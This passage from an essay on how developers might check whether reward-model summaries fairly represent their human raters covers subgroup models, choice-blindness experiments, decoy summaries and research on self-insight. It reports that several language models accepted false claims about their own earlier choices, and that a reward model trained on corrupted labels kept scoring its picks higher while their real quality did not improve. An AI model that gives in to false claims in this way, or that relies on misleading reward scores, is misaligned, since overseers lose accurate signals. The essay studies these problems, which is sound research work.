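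Developers can also let people write down what is missing, and some evidence suggests this helps. Tessler and colleagues had 245 participants in 50 groups criticise a group statement, then rank new statements that the system had written with or without their criticisms. Participants ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher, even after the researchers accounted for length. The criticisms apparently gave the system useful information that it hadn't got from the original opinions.

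Revising a reward model is harder than revising a paragraph, though. The developer may have to collect new comparisons that include the missing option, then retrain the model. If the company has already decided that its chatbot will answer medical questions, Joan can explain her objection at length and the company may still not consider it. I think this is the strongest part of Robertson and Salehi's argument, because asking better questions can't solve this problem.

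### Separate models, subgroup results and published dissent

If raters really are divided, the developer could train a separate model for each group. In the brevity example, each model would predict 90% of its group's choices, whereas the pooled model predicts 58% of all choices. Joan could then recognise her own preferences in a summary of the model for raters who prefer detail.

To do this, the developer needs to know which group each rater belongs to. Raters' past choices would show this if the records identify who made each choice. Without that information, Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers, but the same approach failed with the sentences.

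Demographic groups may be a poor substitute. Suppose the 100 raters come equally from two countries, and 35 raters in one and 25 in the other prefer brevity. Separate national models would correctly predict 66% and 50% of choices, an average of 58%, which is the same as the pooled model. Joan could still say that her country's model doesn't represent her.

With separate models, the developer also has to decide which one each user gets. The chatbot could ask users whether they prefer short answers. But on a question such as whether to give out dangerous information, a company may want the same rule for everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest personalised models, or a vote, for conflicts that no shared value can resolve.

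The Habermas Machine uses a single reward model to predict each person's preferences separately, based on what that person wrote. This would suit a member check well. It would be fair to ask Joan to judge the answers the model predicted she would prefer, and she could then separately judge the voting rule that combined everyone's predictions.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, points out that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. It also warns that the predictions need to be equally accurate for everyone, and that language models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English. A developer using this approach should therefore check whether some groups recognise their predictions less often than others.

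If the developer keeps one pooled model, it can at least report endorsement separately for each group. Suppose 57 of the 60 raters who prefer brevity accept it as the rule for everyone, but only 12 of the 40 who prefer detail do. Overall acceptance would be 69%, which hides that most of the raters who prefer detail reject the rule. Smaller groups give less precise figures. With 12 acceptances out of 40, the acceptance rate among similar raters could plausibly be from about 18% to 45%.

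Developers should group people by how they judged as well as by demographics. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, gender and race didn't significantly predict which process people preferred, but attitudes to AI did predict how satisfied they were. A developer who reported only the usual demographic groups might find similar endorsement in all of them and miss an important split that doesn't follow demographics.

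Publishing dissent gives readers the reasons behind the figures. The developer could print the summary alongside a statement from the 40 dissenting raters, perhaps that brief answers leave beginners stuck. It could ask those raters to approve the wording, which would itself be a small member check. This takes little effort and would help outsiders judge whether the majority's rule was reasonable, although a very small group might need protection from being identified.

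Reporting subgroup figures or publishing an objection doesn't change what the chatbot does. I think the developer should first try having the chatbot give different people different answers where that is easy, as with brevity, before settling for a published objection. If everyone has to have the same rule, reporting who rejected it and why may be the best the developer can do for those who did.

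## When raters accept a summary that is wrong

Reporting acceptance by group doesn't help much if raters would have accepted a false summary almost as readily. In experiments, people accept false accounts of their own choices surprisingly often. One of those experiments used the kind of comparison used to train reward models.

### Swapping the answer a rater chose

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person compared 20 pairs of AI answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, and picked the better one. After each of ten comparisons, participants saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to give reasons. On four of these pages, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected.

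In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the participant wrote a justification without saying that anything was wrong. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants did this for all four of their swaps.

Wu had language models sort the justifications by which answer they described, then checked the results by hand. In 42 cases (21% of all swaps), the reasons fitted only the answer the participant had rejected. One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer about the planet Venus, was then shown the other, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate". In 69 cases (34.5%), the reasons fitted the original choice, although it was no longer on the screen. One participant praised the further details about Columbus's aims, which appeared only in the original answer. The other 71 justifications (35.5%), such as "Good response. I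 like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

So participants clearly adopted the rejected answer as their own in only 42 cases. People who described their original choice may have noticed the swap and kept quiet, or may have written from memory without reading the page closely. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who hadn't objected to any of their swaps described the manipulation.

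Many of the pairs may also have been hard to choose between. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotations don't record a preference, because people will answer when asked even if they have no opinion. If participants had little preference between two answers, it is less surprising that they didn't notice a swap.

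*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) first demonstrated this effect, called choice blindness, with faces. Its 120 participants chose the more attractive of two women in photographs. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants objected at once to 13% of the 354 swaps, or at most 26% if swaps they mentioned only afterwards are included. They sounded as confident about the swapped faces as about their real choices, and their reasons were just as detailed.

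People notice more often when the choice concerns their moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse the meaning of two of them before discussing the answers. Participants immediately corrected 33.8% of the reversals for statements of general principle and 48.6% for statements about current issues, such as government surveillance of email. They noticed more often when they had agreed or disagreed strongly, but even the most extreme ratings went uncorrected 31.4% of the time. Just over half (53%) argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

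Some people notice a swap but don't object to it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and asked which pairs it had affected, the share of swaps that participants had either reported or identified rose to 92%. Their pupils had also widened at swapped photographs they hadn't objected to. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it.

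Each photograph stayed on the screen for five seconds, and two photographs are probably easier to tell apart than two paragraphs, so Wu's participants may have noticed far fewer swaps. Whether raters notice matters to a developer because an easier way to object would help only those who notice that something is wrong.

Replacing the raters with language models wouldn't reliably avoid the problem. Wu also had 15 models compare answers, then told each one matter-of-factly that it had preferred the other answer, although it could still see the earlier exchange. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When the models had given no reasons for their choices, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When Wu described the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91.4% of the time. These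 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer who wanted to use models as raters would still have to test them with wrong summaries.

### Training on flipped labels

Wu's remaining experiment tested how a reward model performs when many of its training labels are wrong. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the HH-RLHF training pairs, then trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. With 30% of the labels flipped, the smaller model still scored more than 61% of test pairs the way people had, only 4.5 percentage points lower than with no labels flipped.

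The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain why accuracy holds up. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time. If someone flips 30% of the labels at random, A wins (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 62% of the recorded comparisons. The score gap shrinks from ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, to ln(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. But A still scores higher, and accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

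Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap, and flipping about 33% halved the larger model's. A smaller gap can be appropriate, since training on less consistent choices should make a model less confident. It is more worrying that, with 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model reversed about 20% of the verdicts it gave when trained on the original labels. Its scores also became more correlated with length, rising from 0.16 to 0.29. A faithful summary might therefore show that length had become more important even when accuracy had hardly changed.

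With half of the labels flipped, the model learned nothing useful. Wu used it to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each request, and the model trained on the original labels scored these picks no higher than random ones. The faulty model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

The accuracy result makes the faulty models look slightly better than they would in practice, because Wu left the labels on the test pairs unchanged. A developer's held-out comparisons would contain the same kinds of errors as the training data. If a random 30% of those labels were wrong, a model that matched 62% of the original labels would match only about 55% of the recorded ones. The developer would notice such a low figure but couldn't tell whether the labels or the model caused it.

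Wu's participants clicked on the answer they preferred before the swap, so missing the swap didn't change the recorded choice. These findings don't mean that raters' labels are wrong 91% of the time, or even 30%. But choice blindness suggests that some choices are weakly held, which is a reason to expect unstable labels. The instability probably isn't random. When Wu flipped only the 30% of labels where the score gap was smallest, the smaller model reversed 40% of its verdicts, compared with 23% when Wu flipped the clearest cases. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistencies in their data didn't cancel out.

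### From a swapped answer to a summary

Raters would probably accept a wrong summary less often than Wu's 91%, because Wu's page stated as a fact that the participant had picked the answer and asked only for reasons. A member check asks whether the description is right, which gives a doubtful rater an obvious chance to say no. Still, people sometimes accept an option they didn't choose even after being told to look for swaps.

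A summary also describes a general rule. Joan may know that she looks for warnings without remembering which of two answers about Columbus she preferred, and she probably has firmer views about warnings than about Columbus. In that respect, the experiment on moral opinions, where people immediately noticed a third to a half of the reversals, is a better guide than Wu's experiment.

Other differences make false acceptance more likely. Wu's participants saw the wrong answer about a second after choosing, while Joan may receive the summary months later. "You selected this response" is either true or false, but "raters favoured longer answers" can be true despite many exceptions. If Joan tries to remember choosing a long answer, she will succeed, because every rater chooses some. She also has no memory of what the other 399 raters did.

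The closest experiment to showing raters a false summary comes from *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, 113 people answered 12 questions on which the left-wing and right-wing coalitions disagreed. The experimenter secretly replaced each person's answers with ones that favoured the other side, altering 6.8 on average, and asked the person to explain some of the answers. People corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenter then added up the answers with them, and 92% accepted a total that contradicted how they had meant to vote or, if they were undecided, their own original answers.

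Hall and colleagues point out that those participants had good reason to accept the total, because they had watched the experimenter calculate it from what looked like their own answers. A false summary wouldn't normally come with proof like that, but a developer could unintentionally produce something similar by attaching examples. Ten real comparisons in which Joan picked the longer answer would make "you favoured longer answers" look proven, even if she had picked the shorter one in most of the others.

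In all of these experiments, some people gave fluent, specific reasons for choices they hadn't made, and this is the finding that carries over best to raters. If Joan accepts a summary and explains convincingly why long answers are better, her explanation adds little evidence that the summary is right beyond her "yes".

### Why a developer needs decoys

To find out how many raters would accept a wrong summary, the developer has to show some of them a deliberately wrong one, called a decoy. The developer picks these raters at random and gives the rest the accurate summary, with the same layout and covering letter. Like a placebo in a drug trial, the decoy shows how much agreement the developer would have got even if the summary were wrong.

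A decoy has to be wrong about the model, not just surprising. The developer can use the prediction test to confirm that it is wrong. Someone who uses the decoy to predict the model's verdicts should do no better than someone with no summary.

People accept false descriptions for several reasons, and each calls for a different decoy. To test whether raters build reasons around whatever they are told, as in the swap experiments, the decoy should reverse a specific finding. Some raters would read "raters on this project favoured longer answers" and others "raters on this project favoured shorter answers", and both groups would give reasons. If both groups accept what they read equally often and defend it equally well, they are probably basing their reasons on the summary.

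The developer could also ask raters how sure they are. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, people were less confident about altered political answers even when they hadn't objected to them. Lower confidence may not be a reliable sign, though, since Johansson and colleagues found no difference in how certain people sounded.

When raters are divided, as in the brevity example, a reversed decoy can be true of some of them. If the records allow it, the developer should compare each rater's reply with that rater's own choices before counting the reply as a false acceptance.

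### Descriptions that fit almost anyone

Raters can also accept a summary because it is too general to be wrong. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer describes a trick he played on 39 students. They filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later each received a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself".

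Thirty-four of the 39 students gave the sketch at least 4 out of 5 for revealing their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, but only two students accepted all 13 statements as true, so at least 14 gave the top score to a sketch they partly rejected or doubted. The student who accepted the fewest statements, five, still gave the questionnaire 4 out of 5 as a way of revealing personality. Forer concluded that overall ratings mislead more than judgments of individual statements do. A developer should therefore ask raters about each statement in a summary separately, and be wary of overall questions like "Does this model represent you?"

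The students may have had sensible reasons to accept the statements. Dickson and Kelly (1985) review later experiments in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* and argue that people accept many such statements because the statements are true and there is nothing to compare them with. It is a mistake to treat this acceptance as evidence that the test works.

Telling people that a machine wrote the description doesn't seem to make them much more sceptical. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, researchers gave every participant the same vague report and said that an algorithm had written it from their answers. Participants gave its accuracy an average rating of 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

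The equivalent for a reward model might be "raters valued clear, helpful answers, but wanted more detail when the question called for it". Joan would rightly accept this, but she would have accepted it whatever the model had learned. In the data, nearly all raters would accept the summary, regardless of how each had judged. The decoy should be a generic summary like this one, or a real summary from an unrelated project. If as many raters accept the decoy as accept the summary of their own project, their acceptance doesn't show that they recognised anything particular to that project.

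Raters may even score the real summary below the generic one when the real one is correct. Dickson and Kelly describe a study in which students rated a generic sketch as more accurate than their actual test results, but also as less specific to them. People seem able to tell accuracy from specificity when asked directly, so the developer could ask raters whether the summary fits their project better than it would fit others.

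Raters catch specific errors more easily. In other studies that Dickson and Kelly review, researchers gave students their real personality profile and a reversed version of it. Advanced students could reliably pick out the real one. Second-year students failed in one experiment and succeeded in another, which suggests that beginners have the ability but only weakly. The same raters can therefore falsely accept reversed decoys and generic decoys at very different rates.

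The decoy should also be about as flattering as the real summary, since people accept favourable descriptions more readily. *Depolarizing American voters* describes experiments in which researchers gave voters false feedback that made them appear more open to the rival candidate. The researchers suspect the results might have been different if they had called participants "wishy-washy" instead of open-minded. If raters had to choose between "raters rewarded careful answers" and "raters rewarded padding", their choice would mostly reflect which description was more flattering.

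### Agreeing by habit and agreeing with the boss

Some people tend to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* describes one explanation, that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it and only afterwards reconsider whether it is true. Reconsidering takes effort, so tired or uninterested people may skip it. A rater who makes hundreds of comparisons a week and is then asked to approve a list of 15 statements may well skip it too.

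A rater with this habit accepts contradictory statements. The developer can detect this by including a reversed version of the real statement in the same questionnaire, some distance from the original. If a rater agrees both that the group favoured longer answers and that it favoured shorter ones, those responses aren't evidence of the group's preference about length.

*Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversing items is almost never a good way to prevent or deal with such biases. That is a fair warning about using reversed statements to correct people's scores, but a decoy is only meant to measure how often people agree with something false. The wording still matters, because if the decoy is "raters did not favour longer answers", someone who misses the "not" while reading quickly will look like a habitual agreer. "Raters favoured shorter answers" avoids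 this.

It isn't clear that talking to raters would reduce acquiescence. *Applying an extended theoretical framework for data collection mode* cites one review that found no difference between postal, telephone and face-to-face surveys, and other studies that found more acquiescence by telephone than in person.

Raters may also agree with a summary because it comes from the people who pay them. None of the experiments here tested that directly, but some tested related kinds of deference. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues ran three experiments in which the experimenters gave signs of being competent or incompetent. Participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less competent. Apparently, people who trust the experimenter are more likely to doubt themselves, or at least to say nothing.

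Paid raters have another reason to stay quiet. Wu recruited only people whose previous work on Prolific had an approval rate of at least 95%. Workers who need to keep that rate high might decide not to tell a client that its website is wrong. If so, their silence is even weaker evidence of consent than silence was in the interview studies.

To measure deference, the developer can send the same decoy to two random groups of raters. One group would get it from the company, and the other from independent researchers who promise not to pass on names. If 80% accept it from the company and 50% from the researchers, much of the agreement with the company is probably deference. An unflattering decoy, such as "raters often rewarded answers that only looked thorough", may work best. Dickson and Kelly found that people accepted negative feedback more readily from someone of high status, but that the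 person's status otherwise made little difference.

Raters' comments may also reveal objections that their answers don't show. Suppose Joan ticks "yes" beside "raters favoured longer answers" but then writes "I always looked for the safety warning". She is doing what Wu's participants did when they described their original choice under the wrong answer. The developer should follow up on her comment, and probably shouldn't count the tick as recognition.

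Decoys deceive raters, and the effects can outlast the questionnaire. In the Swedish election study, people's voting intentions moved towards the altered result by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a group with unaltered answers. A rater who has just defended a preference for short answers may start choosing them. The developer should tell raters which summaries were false as soon as the check is over, before collecting new comparisons from them.

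## When raters do not recognise an accurate summary

Raters can also make the opposite mistake and reject an accurate summary. Suppose the developer fits a model to Joan's choices alone and tells her, "You favoured longer answers." This describes the model accurately, and she did usually pick the longer answer, but she replies, "I never went by length." How seriously the developer should take her denial depends partly on her self-insight, which is how well her account of what influenced her judgments matches the influences found by statistical analysis.

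### Stated weights and fitted weights

Psychologists measure self-insight with a method called judgment analysis. A person judges many cases, such as patients, each described by the same features, such as age and blood pressure. The researcher fits a regression to the judgments to estimate how much weight each feature had. The person then says how much weight they think they gave each feature, often by dividing 100 points among the features, and the researcher compares the two sets of weights.

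Suppose a regression on Joan's choices gives accuracy 50 points, length 40 and tone 10, but Joan's own estimates are 70, 5 and 25. The correlation between the two sets is 0.44, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Joan correctly identifies accuracy as the most important factor but greatly underestimates the effect of length.

For decades, most researchers thought that people had poor insight into their own judgments. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, describe a 1972 study in which 13 professional stockbrokers judged stocks using eight features. The weights the stockbrokers said they gave these features had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their judgments. People in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor features and understate that of major ones. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of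 Patient Management*, similarly found that, on average, only four of the 12 or 13 facts about a patient influenced a family doctor's decisions, but the doctors overrated the importance of some of the others.

*"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) describes a study in which university teachers proposed salaries for colleagues from anonymous profiles. Forty of them also stated how they weighted the information in the profiles. For all 40, weights fitted by regression predicted further judgments better than the stated weights did, so the regression had captured something the teachers couldn't report.

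People may know even less about how others judge. After a bitter strike at Dow Chemical in 1971, negotiators from both sides re-enacted the talks for researchers. They had dealt with each other for years and were confident that they understood their counterparts' priorities, but they were wrong. Joan has even less information when a developer asks her about the other 399 raters.

### Recognising is easier than describing

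In 1989, Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty asked 40 accounting students who were about to graduate to rate 160 imaginary job offers, each with 19 attributes, and fitted a set of weights to each student's ratings. Eleven students agreed to come back and try to pick out their own weights from all 40 sets, and seven succeeded. If they had guessed at random, the chance of seven or more succeeding would have been about two in a billion.

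Reilly and Doherty (1992) repeated the finding in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*. In both studies, the usual comparison of stated and fitted weights still showed only poor to moderate self-insight. Many participants could therefore recognise weights that they couldn't state accurately.

Doherty and his co-authors compare recognising your own weights to recognising your own face. Few people can describe their face well in words and numbers, but anyone can pick it out of a set of pictures. Stating weights requires a person to recall what mattered and turn it into numbers on an unfamiliar scale, while recognising them may only require knowing one or two unusual things about yourself. For example, a student who cared far more than most about location could rule out nearly every other set of weights without knowing the other 18. So the seven students needn't have known their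 weights in much detail. The 11 who returned may also have been more interested in their own decisions than the 29 who didn't.

Clare Harries and colleagues gave a similar test to practising doctors in *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000). The 32 doctors had made prescribing decisions for 130 imaginary patients and rated the importance of 13 facts about the patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, one of them their own, and named the three that seemed closest to how they decided. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Remembering particular numbers might have helped some of Reilly and Doherty's participants, but these doctors are unlikely to have done so after ten months.

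The doctors did hardly any better when the charts showed importance ratings that they had stated themselves, which half of them failed to recognise. A rater's failure to recognise fitted weights therefore isn't strong evidence that the weights are wrong. If Joan rejects a summary several months after making her comparisons, she might also reject her own earlier description of how she judged.

A developer could test Joan this way by showing her the model fitted to her choices alongside models fitted to other raters' choices. If she picks out her own after saying that she never went by length, the developer should trust her denial less. But the students and doctors saw every feature named in every case they judged. Nobody labels the features of a chatbot's answer for Joan, so she may find it harder to connect a chart of weights with anything she remembers.

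### How well people can report their weights

Recent research has found much better self-insight in some settings. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran two studies on choosing homes to rent and one on choosing films to watch, with 300 people recruited for each. Participants made 100 choices between two options, each with nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered. The models fitted to their choices allowed for common shortcuts that older studies had ignored, such as going by a single attribute.

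The average correlation between a person's stated and fitted weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 for films. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the result. The scientists' average prediction was 0.44, the same as the correlation for Joan's invented weights above. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more.

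About half of the participants who chose between homes used a single attribute, which is easy to report. When these participants were excluded, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Participants had more trouble saying how they had combined the attributes. Only 35 to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, though guessing would have been right about 17% of the time.

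To test whether participants knew anything that their choices didn't reveal, the researchers paid observers to work out each participant's weights from that person's choices. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Participants therefore had some private knowledge of how they had chosen, perhaps from introspection or from memories of similar decisions. A developer who has Joan's complete record therefore still has good reason to listen to her.

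It is hard to know which raters to listen to, though. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people felt they had into themselves. A developer can therefore learn little about how well raters know their own minds by asking them.

Other recent results are less encouraging. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, report that earlier research typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between the weights people state and the weights fitted to their choices. In their own four studies, participants chose among three imaginary schools 14 times, and the average correlations were between 0.34 and 0.54. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a general sample. If participants had chosen by their stated weights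 instead of their fitted ones, 16 to 21% of their choices would have differed.

Even perfect self-knowledge would have produced a correlation below 1 in these studies, because the fitted weights are imprecise. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, the correlation was only about 0.79. Real participants in their first study reached 0.52, which is well short of perfect self-knowledge, but not as far short as a comparison with 1 would suggest.

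The researchers also calculated different correlations. Morris and colleagues compared the attributes within each person, so participants did well if they knew which attributes mattered most to them, and could partly succeed by assuming they wanted what most people want. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on each attribute, which tests whether those who say they care more than others about graduation rates really do, and that assumption doesn't help there. Cash and Oppenheimer's lower figures are therefore probably a better guide to whether Joan knows how she differs from other raters, and Morris and colleagues' higher figures to whether she knows what mattered most to her.

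Raters may do worse than either set of figures suggests. Both groups saw tables of named attributes and reported their weights in the same session. Morris and colleagues also told their participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, and they acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when it isn't presented explicitly. Joan reads paragraphs of text, and she may have to report how she judged them months afterwards.

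### When the model or the question is at fault

When a person's stated weights differ from the fitted ones, the person isn't necessarily wrong. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the researcher and the participant are both trying to reconstruct the same decisions, one from statistics and the other from memory, and either can get them wrong. In one case, Rakow applied judgment analysis to a formula that used seven features to predict whether a university would offer someone a place. The analysis detected only five of them, so a person who truthfully reported using all seven would have seemed to lack self-insight.

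Features that usually occur together cause a related problem. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who treats being overweight and having high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. If an experiment separates the two, the doctor may rely on one in some cases and the other in the rest. The regression then gives each a moderate weight, although the doctor correctly says both are very important.

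The question can also be about the wrong thing. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People tended to pick the rightmost pair, but said they had chosen by quality and denied that position mattered. Newell and Shanks think this account may have been honest. If people looked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they would end up with the last pair while thinking only about quality.

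Joan may be right about length in the same way. If longer answers struck her as more thorough, thoroughness was her reason, even though length predicts her choices. She and the developer might agree about every choice she made but disagree about whether "length" describes her reason. The developer could ask her to compare an answer with a version padded with filler. If she picks the padded version and calls it more thorough, length is influencing her judgment of thoroughness.

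People can describe their own judgments much more accurately when asked better questions. Newell and Shanks mention a study that used structured interviews to ask flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of the 19 instructors, their answers predicted their judgments better than the fitted weights did. A developer who only asks Joan to tick "yes" or "no" may therefore miss a description she could give that is more accurate than the summary.

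Harries tested whether her doctors knew their weights but couldn't state them, and whether the mismatch came from using a linear model, and she rejected both explanations. But in a task where the doctors chose which facts about a patient to reveal, their importance ratings matched the facts they looked at better than the facts that affected their decisions.

Joan may likewise correctly remember looking for a warning in every answer, but still have chosen the longer answer. Her memory and a summary that she favoured longer answers would then both be accurate.

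### Raters with no stable preference

Some raters have no settled preference to recognise. Survey researchers call answers given without a real opinion "non-attitudes". Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbots' replies, and found an annotator who had rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

They examined 44 cases in which an annotator had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. For example, one annotator gave a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Because all 44 cases involved inconsistent scores, they can't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings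 in general.

Ratings also varied with wording. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, annotators sometimes rated two requests that meant the same thing. In 16.7% of these cases, the annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped 18.6% of majority verdicts on harmfulness because inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. The less consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so the removal made the verdicts stricter.

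The stricter verdicts aren't necessarily better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent even without thinking about the ratings. Consistency checks also don't detect when annotators interpret the question differently. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will look reliable.

Choices between two responses are also unstable, particularly when the preference is slight. In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called one response much better preferred it again three days later in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9%). When they had called it only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 (58.6%). Random choices would have matched less than half the time, because participants could also say the responses were about the same.

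With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The people who came back may also have been more reliable than most. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) warn in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions* that less consistent participants are the most likely to drop out of repeat tests, which makes the results look better than they should.

The researchers who ran the repeat test evaluated their models only on strong preferences. Since training often ignores how strong a preference was, a reward model may learn a good deal from choices that raters wouldn't make again.

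When raters are unsure, their choices mostly cancel out if they choose at random, but not if they share a habit. Suppose raters have a real preference, unrelated to length, in 60% of comparisons. In the other 40% they have no preference, but they pick the longer answer 70% of the time because it looks as if more work went into it. Longer answers then win (0.6 × 0.5) + (0.4 × 0.7) = 58% of all comparisons.

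A reward model trained on these choices would learn to favour longer answers, and a summary describing that preference would be accurate. But if the developer asked Joan whether she favoured longer answers, she would probably think of the comparisons in which she had an opinion. Length did not affect her choices in those, so she would say no.

### Four reasons for rejecting a summary

When Joan says "I never went by length", the model may be wrong about her, or she may not realise what influenced her choices. She may also have changed her mind since she made the comparisons, or know that she favoured long answers and not want to admit it. The developer can narrow this down by checking her original choices between answers that differed mainly in length, having her choose between similar pairs now, and asking her to guess which answers she originally picked.

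| Why Joan says no | Original choices | Choices now | Guesses about original choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong about her | No lean towards length | No lean | No lean |
| She lacks self-insight | Lean towards length | Lean | No lean |
| She has changed her mind | Lean towards length | No lean | Could go either way |
| She disowns the habit | Lean towards length | Usually a lean | Lean |

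To check whether the model is wrong, the developer can count Joan's choices in pairs that differ in length but not in warnings. If she picked the longer answer in 20 of 40 such pairs, she is probably right, and the model has attributed her preference for warnings to length. If she picked it in 30 of the 40, the model is probably right, because a rater with no preference for length would do that only about once in 900 tries. If there are too few such pairs on record, the developer can ask her to judge new ones, but if she shows no preference in those, she may have changed her mind since her earlier judgments.

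A rater with no stable preferences would also show no lean, so it helps to repeat some of the pairs. If Joan has firm views about something other than length, she should mostly make the same choices again, while a rater who answers more or less at random won't.

If Joan favoured longer answers both then and now, her guesses about which answers she picked can show whether she knows it. The developer should collect these guesses before she sees the summary, or she may repeat what it says. Paying her for correct guesses, as Morris and colleagues paid their observers, would encourage her to report what she did instead of what she wishes she had done. If she guesses that she picked the answers with warnings, but the record shows that she picked the long ones, she probably lacks self-insight. The comparison with padded answers is still worth doing, in case she only objects to the word "length".

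A change of mind is easy to confuse with ordinary inconsistency. In the repeat test, raters reversed about a third of their choices after three days, although nobody had tried to change their minds. And if the developer repeats only pairs in which Joan picked the longer answer, any inconsistency will look like a move away from length. The developer therefore needs a second group of raters who repeat their own pairs without seeing a summary. Suppose both groups originally picked the longer answer 75% of the time. If the rate falls to 70% in the group that saw no summary and to 50% in the group that did, the summary probably changed people's minds. If it falls to 50% in both groups, something else, such as new guidelines, caused the change.

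The wording of the question also affects the answer. Cash and Oppenheimer told participants to think back to the choices they had made, not to say how important each attribute seemed now. If the developer asks only "Is length important to you?", a rater who has changed her mind will truthfully say no, and the developer may wrongly conclude that she never favoured length.

Finally, Joan may know that she favoured long answers and reject the summary because she thinks that was a bad way to judge, much as R2 at the food charity rejected a model that matched his choices. Asking raters separately whether they recognise the summary and whether they endorse it should help, although some may still say no to both, because people's accounts of their decisions can shift towards their ideals. Harries found that her doctors' stated weights partly reflected an ideal way of deciding, and that the doctors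 agreed more in how they said they decided than in how they actually decided. If raters' explanations all match the project's guidelines but their choices don't, the raters are probably describing how they think they should have judged.

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same rater. Joan might not realise that she favours long answers until she reads the summary, then disown the habit and stop. Her next batch of comparisons would show no preference for length, so the old model would no longer describe her accurately.

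## Running the check, reading the answers and acting on them

Reading a summary can change how Joan judges, so a developer has only one chance to ask her beforehand and should decide the order of the steps before starting. The table gives one possible protocol. Researchers have used most of the steps separately, in interview studies, annotation projects or psychology experiments, but apparently nobody has combined them to check a reward model. Few of the steps that researchers have used have been shown to improve the results.

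| Step | Used before? |
|---|---|
| 1. Invite raters at random, including some who have left | Proposal |
| 2. Contact each rater up to three times and report how many reply | Yes, in interview studies |
| 3. Hold the session soon after the rater's last comparisons | Proposal |
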